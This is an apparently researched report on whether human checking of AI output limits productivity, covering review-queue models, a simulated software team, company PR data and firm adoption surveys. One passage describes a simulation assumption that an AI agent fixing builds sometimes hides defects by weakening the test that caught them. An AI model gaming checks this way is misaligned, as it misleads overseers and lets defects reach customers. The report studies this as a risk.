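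Bartolucci and Vivo derive θ from the queue, as the loss from the extra waiting that a little more review causes. θ grows with the inverse square of the team's spare capacity, so halving that capacity quadruples θ if nothing else changes. In their worked case, κ and K are both 2 and the number of arriving tasks stays the same, but risky drafts become more common. As reviewers spend more time on these drafts, θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32 and the threshold from 11% to 33%. Review of a draft with a 25% chance of error falls from about 26 minutes to none, and review of one with a 50% chance falls from about 46 minutes to 13.

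This result depends heavily on who deals with escaped errors. Bartolucci and Vivo hold K fixed, but congestion raises K too if the same team has to make the repairs. Suppose the only loss from an escaped error is μ_R hours of the team's own time, valued at the same θ per hour. Then K equals θμ_R, θ cancels, and the threshold is 1/(κμ_R) whether the team is busy or not. Skipping checks in a busy week makes sense if the repairs will come in a quieter one, or if customers or another department will deal with the errors.

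Lijo built a separate model with the same kind of threshold, in which a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough to need no checking. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it is missed. Checking then saves time when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best amount of checking is about 12 minutes per draft for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and under a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error.

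By the same reasoning, a false sense of security can lose more time than it saves. Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in company briefs, and 30% of the briefs contained an error. When told the true rate, the reviewer caught every error. When told that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer of the nine possible lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values in its prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Because the experiment used one AI model that was given those values, it tests the logic and not how people behave.

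People seem to respond to queues less than the theory recommends. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, derived a similar rule for diagnostic services, where more testing delays other customers. When *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested such rules in a laboratory, participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long, which led to lower accuracy and higher congestion costs than necessary. Reviewers also get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose judgment worsens as more of an agent's actions arrive for approval. In the model, safety first rises with the share of actions sent for approval, then falls, so sending every action to a person is less safe than sending only some.

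### When AI rescues an overloaded team

If more work arrives than a team can do by hand, its backlog grows every week. AI can stop this only if it reduces the human time per task and the team uses it on enough of the tasks. The smallest sufficient share is

x_c = (λτ_H − C) / [λ(τ_H − τ_A)]

The numerator is the excess work per hour, and the denominator is the work per hour that AI would save if it handled every task. In the running example, a team that receives 1.1 tasks an hour has to send at least 61% of them through AI. At 1.2 tasks an hour the formula gives 111%, so AI alone can't eliminate the excess even if it handles every task.

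Waits can be long even when the backlog isn't growing. At 1.1 tasks an hour, with every task going through AI, the average wait is still almost 14 hours. Sending a smaller share through AI would make it longer, because the model treats tasks as identical, so whichever route is better for one task is better for all of them. A firm that can tell easy cases from hard ones would do better to split them between the two routes.

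### What a single queue leaves out

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the people as one pooled team. At the payments company, ten engineers may be able to review ordinary changes while only two understand refunds. For changes to refunds, C is only those two engineers' time, and counting all ten would badly overstate it. AI could also free junior staff from drafting while adding to the work of the senior staff who check. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest counting only the scarce reviewers, and a firm that capped agents' work by reviewer hours would need to do the same.

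They also hold the arrival rate fixed, though agents tend to raise it. If a team goes from 0.5 tasks an hour by hand to 0.9 with AI, its average wait rises from 0.55 to 3.11 hours. It also finishes 80% more tasks, so the longer wait may be worthwhile. People may also change the process in response to the queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that kept up with its growing volume of code by routing work around human review. If errors from such work affect customers or other teams, the firm's own records will understate the cost of AI.

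Tasks also arrive more steadily in the basic model than in many offices, where work comes in bursts before deadlines. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to widen the variance wedge, but their approximation for irregular arrivals implies that bursts narrow it, because they lengthen the wait more when each task takes longer. If the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals is 3 instead of 1, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour is 1.55 hours by hand and 1.34 hours with AI. AI then shortens the wait even for a team that is only half busy.

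The model also assumes that AI's error rate stays constant over time, and that reviewers neither learn which errors it tends to make nor lose skill from doing less of the work themselves. It doesn't treat automated checking separately. A firm could represent automated checking as a smaller r or p(r), but that would miss the possibility that a program checks work around the clock without taking up reviewers' time.

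### A simulated software team

In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) drops the assumption that changes arrive for review at a fixed rate. He simulates eight developers who start a new code change as soon as they finish the last, so faster writing sends more changes to the reviewers. The weaker of his two teams has two reviewers, large changes, patchy tests and a release every two working days. The stronger has four reviewers, smaller changes, better tests and a release every two hours. He assumes that AI cuts writing time by 40% but makes changes larger, more prone to defects and 30% slower to review than changes of the same size written without AI.

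When AI writes three-quarters of the changes, the median time from first saving code to releasing it rises by 10% in the weaker team, from 15.7 to 17.4 hours. In the stronger team it falls by 13%, from 5.6 to 4.9 hours. The weaker team's review queue explains much of the difference:

| Share of changes written by AI | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait for review (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
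| 0% | 37% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.79 |
| 75% | 81% | 2.72 |
| 90% | 94% | 10.74 |
| 100% | about 100% | 72 |

In Alenezi's model, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's, waits grow steeply near capacity. But AI helps most when a team is nearly overloaded in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, and hurts most at that point in Alenezi's. The two models differ in whose time AI saves. In Bartolucci and Vivo's, reviewers would otherwise do the whole task themselves, so AI reduces their work. In Alenezi's, developers write and reviewers review with or without AI, so AI saves the developers time and gives the reviewers more to do. A claims office where each handler now checks a draft instead of writing the letter resembles Bartolucci and Vivo's model, while a software firm with a few senior reviewers is closer to Alenezi's.

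Some of the weaker team's apparent gain is illusory. The team releases software 44% more often with AI, but planned releases stay at 2.5 a week and all the extra releases are emergency fixes, so a manager who counted releases would mistake the increase for success.

Alenezi also separates AI that writes code from agents that handle the rest of the process, such as writing tests, repairing failed builds and speeding up releases. On their own, these agents cut the time to release by 22% in the weaker team and 8% in the stronger. But he assumes that an agent repairing a build sometimes hides a defect, such as by weakening the test that caught it. At his assumed rate of 15%, more defects reach the stronger team's customers, because its better tests catch more defects that the agent can then hide.

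None of the AI figures in the simulation was measured directly, so Alenezi reran it with 600 different sets of assumptions. AI-written code shortened the time to release in 13% of the runs for the weaker team and 57% for the stronger one. It also raised the share of releases that failed in about 97% of the runs for both teams. His assumptions make that increase in failures more likely, because AI can introduce fewer defects than people do, but its changes are never smaller or easier to review.

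In one variant, Alenezi let AI speed up writing but had developers start changes only as often as they would have without it. The weaker team's delay disappeared, and its time to release fell slightly, to 15.3 hours. Failed releases still rose from 0.85 to 1.34 a week, compared with 1.64 when volume was not limited. Limiting volume removed the queue but left about three-fifths of the additional failures, which came from the quality and size of the changes.

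In a further comparison in Alenezi's simulation, smaller changes and better tests reduced the failures that AI added, while more reviewers shortened the time to release but had almost no effect on failures. The last finding is partly due to the simulation's assumption that reviewers are as likely to spot a defect with fifty changes waiting as with none. If real reviewers skip more drafts as the queue grows, as Bartolucci and Vivo predict, a shortage of reviewers would cause failures as well as delays.

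## Has code review held back software teams that use AI?

Code review has slowed many software teams that use AI, but how much it limits what they ship depends on whether they insist on review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and five colleagues, covers the best-documented case, a company they followed from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of code changes per engineer roughly doubled, while the share of changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell by almost half.

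Most of this research counts pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. A colleague normally reviews each PR before it becomes part of the product. One PR may correct a typo and another may add a whole feature, so a count of PRs measures activity rather than value.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools and had a lot of new code, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound and not as typical of the industry.

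By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 PRs a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since other things at the company changed too. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on developers having started to use AI in different months. For example, a developer might start in August and go from 20 PRs a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, colleagues whose use of AI hasn't changed might go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%, for reasons that affect everyone. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 leaves a rise of about 18% to attribute to AI.

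The full data covered 802 developers and 196,212 PRs. The main comparison used 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did, according to the usage logs. It assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as the non-adopters'. The two groups' output moved together in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. Some developers may still have changed other habits in the same month that they took up AI.

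Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the original level with the amount of use developers had accumulated by April 2026. The second estimate is less certain because productive developers also accumulate use faster. Developers in the top quarter by usage roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but heavy use may be a result of high output as much as a cause. When the researchers summarized the effect of adoption as a single step, their estimates ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The methods that gave the lowest estimates compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, and few of those colleagues remained by 2026.

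The rest of the doubling occurred in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better models, automated review, or something unrelated to AI could explain it. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied pull requests per developer by between 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

There is little sign that people chopped their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (separate stores of a company's code) created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The researchers had no release records, so they can't tell how much of the additional code became features that customers use.

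### What happened to the reviewers

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company turned to automated review for much of the work.

| Share of PRs that received | Before the growth | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
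| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People still did more reviewing overall. Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume suggests that the number of PRs with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The amount of careful review each person could do seems to have been fairly fixed. The number of PRs that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

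These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the old standard would have limited growth in PRs. If the company had insisted on a written human comment for 39% of PRs, as before, and its reviewers had commented on no more PRs than they actually did, the number of PRs could have grown only 1.7 times instead of 3.1. The true limit would probably have been higher, since reviewers might have found more time if managers had demanded it.

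Delays followed a similar pattern. In 2025, the time from first saving code to merging it grew until the slowest tenth of PRs took 66 hours or more. By early 2026 it had come down. But among PRs that received a written human comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and then fell only to about 73, still above the roughly 63 hours before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer PRs received this kind of careful review.

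PRs that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other PRs of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers needing longer to be satisfied with the code rather than authors redoing the work.

Careful review was therefore scarce at this company, but it was not what limited the number of merged PRs, because the company lowered its standard of checking. The queueing models in the previous section predicted that busy reviewers would skip more checks. This company also changed its process so that more PRs could be merged without human review.

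### Did the missing review matter?

Quality did not get worse on the available measures. The share of PRs that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week after an AI-labelled PR was merged, its author opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other PRs. But the author also opened a new-feature PR 4.8 points more often, which suggests that these authors were busier in general. The difference between the two figures is too small to distinguish from zero.

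The company may not have needed the review it lost. Humans had already been approving about half of all PRs without comment, and many of those reviews may have caught nothing. If reviewers saved their comments for the riskiest changes, the comments they stopped making would have been the least useful. Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that humans would have found.

The other interpretation is that counting reverts and quick fixes misses slow damage. Engineers revert a change only if somebody notices it is wrong, and fewer people were reading the code. They also repair many faults with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix PRs per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than PRs overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Their data didn't cover outages, security flaws, or how hard the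 new code will be to change in two years, when the only person who looked at it may have left.

The evidence suggests that a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, but it provides much less information about rare, serious faults or maintenance. To measure directly what the missing review would have caught, a company in this position could randomly select some of the PRs that were about to skip human review, have people review them carefully, and count the serious faults they find.

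### Does more code become more finished software?

Merged code is not yet a finished product, and the evidence on finished products across many firms is less encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using data from Jellyfish, which sells analytics for engineering teams. They also used staggered difference-in-differences, but compared whole firms that adopted AI at different times instead of colleagues within one firm.

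After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed projects and tasks marked as resolved, which happens once the code is in use. Neither rose significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. At most about half of the growth in pull requests therefore turned into growth in finished work. Larger tasks don't seem to explain the gap, because the time a typical engineer would need for each task, as predicted by a statistical model, did not change.

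After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more pull requests needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review was the bottleneck. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that a revised version of their study from November extends the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers.

This is the most direct evidence that review has held software firms back, but it doesn't show what would fix the problem. If more PRs need revision because agents write worse code, better agents would relieve the bottleneck just as more reviewers would. Firms also chose when to adopt agents, so those that were about to change in other ways may have adopted first. Many engineers at "adopting" firms may have barely used the tools, which would make the measured effects on code and finished work smaller than the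 effects for active users.

An even larger gap appears in a study of 100,000 developers by three economists at MIT and the Wharton School. *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reports its main figures. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. Simpler autocomplete tools raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

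The economists summarize this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that comes after it. The elasticity measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. A standard production function shows what it implies:

Y = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished software, A is the amount of code, and H is the human work of reviewing, integrating and distributing it. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1 and A doubles while H stays fixed, Y rises by 21%. However much A grows, Y never rises by more than 26%. Human work is therefore a milder form of binding constraint, since faster coding always helps but soon helps very little.

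H includes more than review, so the estimate can't show that review is the scarce part. Some of the economists' other results suggest that the constraint comes after review. From mid-2025, developers released more new apps in the main app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. Either the additional apps were poor or customers didn't find them. A firm with either problem could hire more reviewers and still gain little.

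These findings don't contradict the company's doubled PR count. The company may have shipped twice as many useful features, or its additional PRs may have run into the same limits after merging. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the company's release records.

### Why comparing colleagues can hide a queue

Gains are often larger in studies of individual developers than in studies of firms, partly because the two measure different things. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), a large study of individuals, covers 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. An experiment would have meant taking Copilot, an AI coding assistant, away from engineers who already relied on it, so the researchers compared each engineer's heavy-use weeks with their other weeks.

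Engineers completed 40.5% more PRs in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same amount of time spent in coding tools and web browsers. The gain was 21% in weeks of light use and 39% in weeks of moderate use, so use beyond a moderate level added almost nothing. Using AI in Word or Outlook did not predict more PRs, and the gain was largest, at 70%, for PRs that touched seven or more files. Both findings suggest that the effect is real, but Heilman and colleagues can't rule out that engineers turned to Copilot in weeks when they had easier tasks or more motivation.

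Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' PRs in weeks when they used AI heavily, so writing more code did not reduce reviewing. This is mildly reassuring about review capacity, but a count of reviews doesn't measure how careful they were, and people may review more because more PRs are waiting.

The comparison would miss much of a review bottleneck even if one existed. If AI fills up the review queue and everyone's PRs wait three days longer, the delay affects engineers who used AI heavily that week and those who used it lightly. The analysis removes anything that affects all engineers in a given week, including a delay like this. The study also counts any PR that its author completes within 28 days, so a wait that grows from one day to ten leaves the count unchanged. The estimate of 1.5 times in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* likewise leaves out the effect of the company's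 shift to automated review, because the shift reached all developers at the same time.

Randomized trials are better at showing whether AI made a developer faster, but the best-known ones have the same limitation. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) recounts that the 16 experienced open-source developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. People still cite this result, but it reflects the tools of February to June 2025.

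*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR started in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. In the raw results (METR, 2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on completion time.

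METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Lower pay probably discouraged some people too, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked, because AI also changes which tasks people choose.

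Even with full cooperation, a trial like this would mainly measure the time of the person who does the task. If an AI-assisted change took a colleague twice as long to review, the trial wouldn't count the extra time. If reviewers fell behind, changes written with and without AI would wait in the same queue, so comparing them would show no difference. To detect a shared bottleneck, researchers would have to randomize whole teams that don't share reviewers. Comparisons between firms, like the one by Chen and Stratton, include delays that everyone in a firm shares, but they leave the cause less certain.

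### What telemetry and surveys add

The most dramatic figures on code review come from Faros, which sells software that measures engineering teams. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of customer telemetry (records that work tools generate automatically) covering 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most.

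Between those periods, the median time that PRs spent in review rose by 441.5%. The median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%, and the number of PRs merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Incidents, such as outages, rose by 242.7% per PR. Developers also completed 66% more large features each, which suggests that review did not stop most additional work from getting finished.

Telemetry can show where work waits, which trials of individual tasks can't. But Faros has no comparison group, so its figures include the effects of everything else that changed over the two years, such as layoffs or new products. It also left out measures with no statistically significant link to AI use, which makes the picture look more dramatic. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Incidents per PR more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%, which would require the number of PRs to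 fall by more than half, yet merged PRs per developer rose by 16.2%. The figures may come from different groups of teams, or be averages that can't be combined, so nobody should multiply them together or treat any one of them as the effect of AI.

It is also unclear how much this evidence applies to agents. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the PRs in the Faros data without a person starting the process. The Microsoft study covers Copilot in code editors and excludes its command-line version. Both sources mostly describe people who write code with AI. Teams that hand entire tasks to agents may face longer review queues.

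Google's DORA research programme studies software delivery through surveys. Its 2025 report concluded that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that good engineering practices protect against the downsides. Faros disputes this because it found the same decline in quality at firms with and without strong practices. It argues that surveys detect problems late, since developers feel more productive long before they feel the consequences.

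Both could be right about different outcomes. In Alenezi's simulation, AI shortened the time to release only for the stronger team but increased failed releases for both teams. According to Farrag, DORA's own 2024 report also associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery, alongside a 3.4% improvement in code quality. Good practices may keep work moving without preventing all the additional failures.

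### Who does the extra reviewing

Average review loads don't show how unevenly the work is divided. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) divided open-source contributors into four groups by how much they had contributed before Copilot arrived. After it arrived, the most active quarter reviewed code in about 5% more repositories for a given number of PRs, while the other three groups showed no detectable change. The most active quarter also appeared to do about 6% more reviews, though this result is only weakly significant. If a firm's experienced engineers take on most of the additional reviewing in the same way, the firm will overestimate how much it can verify if it goes by total headcount.

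*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries and found that most did not reject a pull request just because AI wrote it. Their willingness to review depended on whether the contributor explained the purpose of the change, kept it small, tested it beyond the automatic checks, answered questions and took responsibility for it after merging. When the contributor doesn't do this work, the reviewer has to. A firm could therefore raise its verification capacity without hiring anyone by requiring contributors to do it before review. However, the survey covers what reviewers say they would do, so it doesn't show how much time such a rule would save.

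In open-source projects, the people who submit code and the people who check it don't share a boss, so a contributor can produce a PR with AI in minutes and leave a volunteer maintainer with an hour of checking. Many projects have responded by restricting what they accept. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement in a contribution. Another study they cite estimated that AI lowered the share of one-time contributors' PRs that projects merged by 18%. Unlike the company with the doubling target, which let more work through with less review, these projects protected their reviewers by turning work away.

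Some public projects have moved back towards human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the merged agent-written PRs in their GitHub sample had received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written PRs. But for 40% of agent-written PRs, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written PRs. Agent-written PRs receive more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

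## Is checking the main barrier for other firms?

Outside software, the evidence that checking holds back AI is much weaker. Businesses that don't use AI mostly say they have no use for it, and those that do use it tend to use it lightly. Workers who rely on AI report spending hours a week checking and correcting its output, but surveys of firms' barriers rarely cover that time.

### Why estimates of adoption range from 18% to 78%

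The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. About 18% said yes at the end of 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*), and 24.6% did in early October 2026 (chart in Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

The question's wording strongly affects the answer. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said yes. It then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents thought the old question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. The wording changed again on October 19, 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*,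 reports that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Later answers may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Other sources give very different figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by number of employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports an index from Ramp, which can see which of its business customers pay for AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of AI use in large companies' annual filings.

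| What the figure counts | When | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
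| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to their executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
| S&P 500 firms with AI in full production use or deeply integrated | 2025 | 21% | Yu and colleagues |

Part of the gap comes from the difference between counting firms and counting workers. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only about 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. In Willison's chart of the Census figures to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50.

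Imagine 99 firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 990. If the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but 59% of employees work at a firm that does.

Allen thinks differences like these are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate only from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives. Much of the remaining gap probably depends on who answers and what they count as use. Senior executives may know more about their firm's AI, or may feel pressure to report some. In the Census survey, about one respondent in ten doesn't know whether the business uses AI, and Allen suggests that others may report only substantial use. That survey's response rate is also low, at around 10% in the months Bonney and colleagues studied.

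Most of these measures count a firm as using AI even if it only occasionally asks a chatbot to polish an email. Yu and colleagues looked for deeper use by having an AI model score the passages about AI in each company's 10-K from 1 to 5. The 10-K is an annual filing in which US law prohibits materially misleading statements. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5, meaning AI was a core part of their strategy and embedded across the business. Two-thirds of those were technology companies. Another 10% of all companies scored 4, meaning AI was in full production use with expected financial results. The method could miss a company that uses AI heavily in its back office and doesn't think investors need to know. Even so, the results suggest that deep use is rare among large companies outside the technology sector, so few of them would yet have faced a serious shortage of people to check AI's work.

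### Wide use, small effects

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. One possible explanation is that checking used up the time AI saved.

Light use could explain the result just as well. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If every employee did the same and got three hours' work done in that time, each would save 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Sales would rise only if the firm used that time profitably. Many executives wouldn't notice an effect that small even if nobody spent any time checking.

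In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. The most common are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues report that production, distribution and sourcing are among the functions least likely to use it. The most common task for generative AI is writing or editing, at 85%.

Catalini and colleagues' theory of verification costs would predict roughly this pattern, since a marketing manager can judge a slogan in seconds. But an agent that reorders stock also needs new software, access to company data and changes to other people's jobs, while drafting a slogan needs none of these. The same pattern would therefore appear if firms were generally slow to reorganize work, and the Census figures can't separate the two explanations.

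Some gains may not show up in the accounts yet. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found positive effects on productivity, but executives perceived larger gains than were measured. They think this is probably because revenue takes time to arrive. Checking could produce the same gap. A manager who drafts a report with AI in ten minutes notices the time saved, but the hour two colleagues spend correcting it appears only in the firm's overall results.

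Studies of firms' performance don't settle the matter. Yu and colleagues found no significant association between AI adoption and revenue per employee, though profit margins followed a J-curve as firms moved towards deep integration. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms with better commercial performance use AI more broadly, but this may be because successful firms have more money and staff for trying it out.

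These surveys are also old by the standards of AI agents. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* answered between November 2025 and January 2026 about the previous three years, when most firms had chat assistants at best. They expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4% overall and 2.25% among US executives. Even those gains would be modest for a technology that can now do days of skilled work in some fields.

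### What firms say stops them

Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not. Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, reports the answers for one state, where businesses could choose more than one reason:

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of North Carolina businesses without such plans |
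| --- | --- |
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% |
| Privacy or security concerns | 22% |
| Cost | 7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 6% |

North Carolina's rates of AI use are close to the national average, so the ranking of its businesses' reasons for not using AI may be typical too. About 56% of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Multiplying that figure by the share of those businesses that saw no use for AI suggests that they make up roughly 36% of all businesses in the state.

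"Not applicable" was even more common in an earlier round of the survey. Manchester Ink Link's *NH businesses lag when it comes to AI use expectations* gives the answers from New Hampshire, where 85.8% chose that reason. The next most common reasons were the view that AI was not mature enough (5.7%), privacy or security (5%), lack of knowledge (4.6%), cost (2.5%) and concern about bias (2.2%). Lack of data and legal restrictions appear to have ranked lower still. The earlier round asked only about AI use in producing goods or services, so the difference between the two states is not evidence of a trend.

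Lack of a use case ranks well ahead of skills, cost, data and regulation. It is much harder to tell where checking ranks, because none of the survey's options covers the time needed to check AI's work or who would answer for its mistakes. The privacy option covers one kind of distrust, and "not mature enough" comes closest to doubt about the output. A manager who had decided that AI's errors would take too long to find could reasonably have ticked "not mature enough", "not applicable" or "other".

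Other surveys also tend to treat checking as a safety practice rather than a possible limit on use. For example, the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), based on 3,503 telephone interviews, covers human oversight in its chapter on trust and safety and has a separate chapter on barriers.

A better list of options would only partly solve the problem, because firms usually don't know how much work checking takes until they have used AI. Researchers would learn more by asking firms that already use AI why they don't use it for more of their work.

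*AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026) surveyed 359 designers who used AI and 84 who didn't about their barriers to using it, and included accuracy and reliability among the options. The two groups clearly differed on only one barrier, low usefulness, which 40.5% of the non-users named. Users and non-users were about equally likely to name accuracy and reliability, although there were too few non-users to show that the rates were the same. Doubts about accuracy evidently didn't stop many designers from starting to use AI, but they could still affect which work designers are willing to give it.

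Differences between industries also suggest that fear of undetected errors does not keep firms away from AI altogether. If it did, adoption should be low where errors do the most harm. But in May 2026 the rate was 33.9% in finance and insurance, compared with 19.8% for all businesses and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In health care and social assistance, the rate rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, faster than the average for all businesses.

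This is weaker evidence against the verification claim than it looks. A clinic counts as a user if its receptionist drafts letters with AI, even if no doctor there would use it for diagnosis. Banks and insurers also employ auditors and compliance staff whose job is to find errors, so they may have more verification capacity than a shop.

The lists of barriers may also omit management. Yu and colleagues cite research by Christos Makridis, who found that workers' use of AI correlated most strongly with whether they thought their organization had a clear AI strategy. A worker who doesn't know which tasks the firm wants to give to AI may hesitate to use it, even if the model is good and a colleague has time to check its output.

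### How much time people spend checking

Surveys of workers cover checking in more detail than surveys of firms do. Glean, a software vendor, uses "botsitting" to mean the work of making AI output usable, which includes giving the AI context as well as finding and correcting its mistakes. According to the business site People Matters, workers in Glean's survey spent an average of 6.4 hours a week botsitting. They spent 37% of their AI-related time supervising, reviewing and correcting, 36% producing work with AI, and 27% learning the tools and building agents.

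That is about an hour of checking for every hour of production, but AI can still save time at that ratio. If an hour of production and an hour of checking replace three hours of work by hand, the worker saves an hour. Without the checking, they would save two. Checking can therefore halve the time saved while AI remains well worth using.

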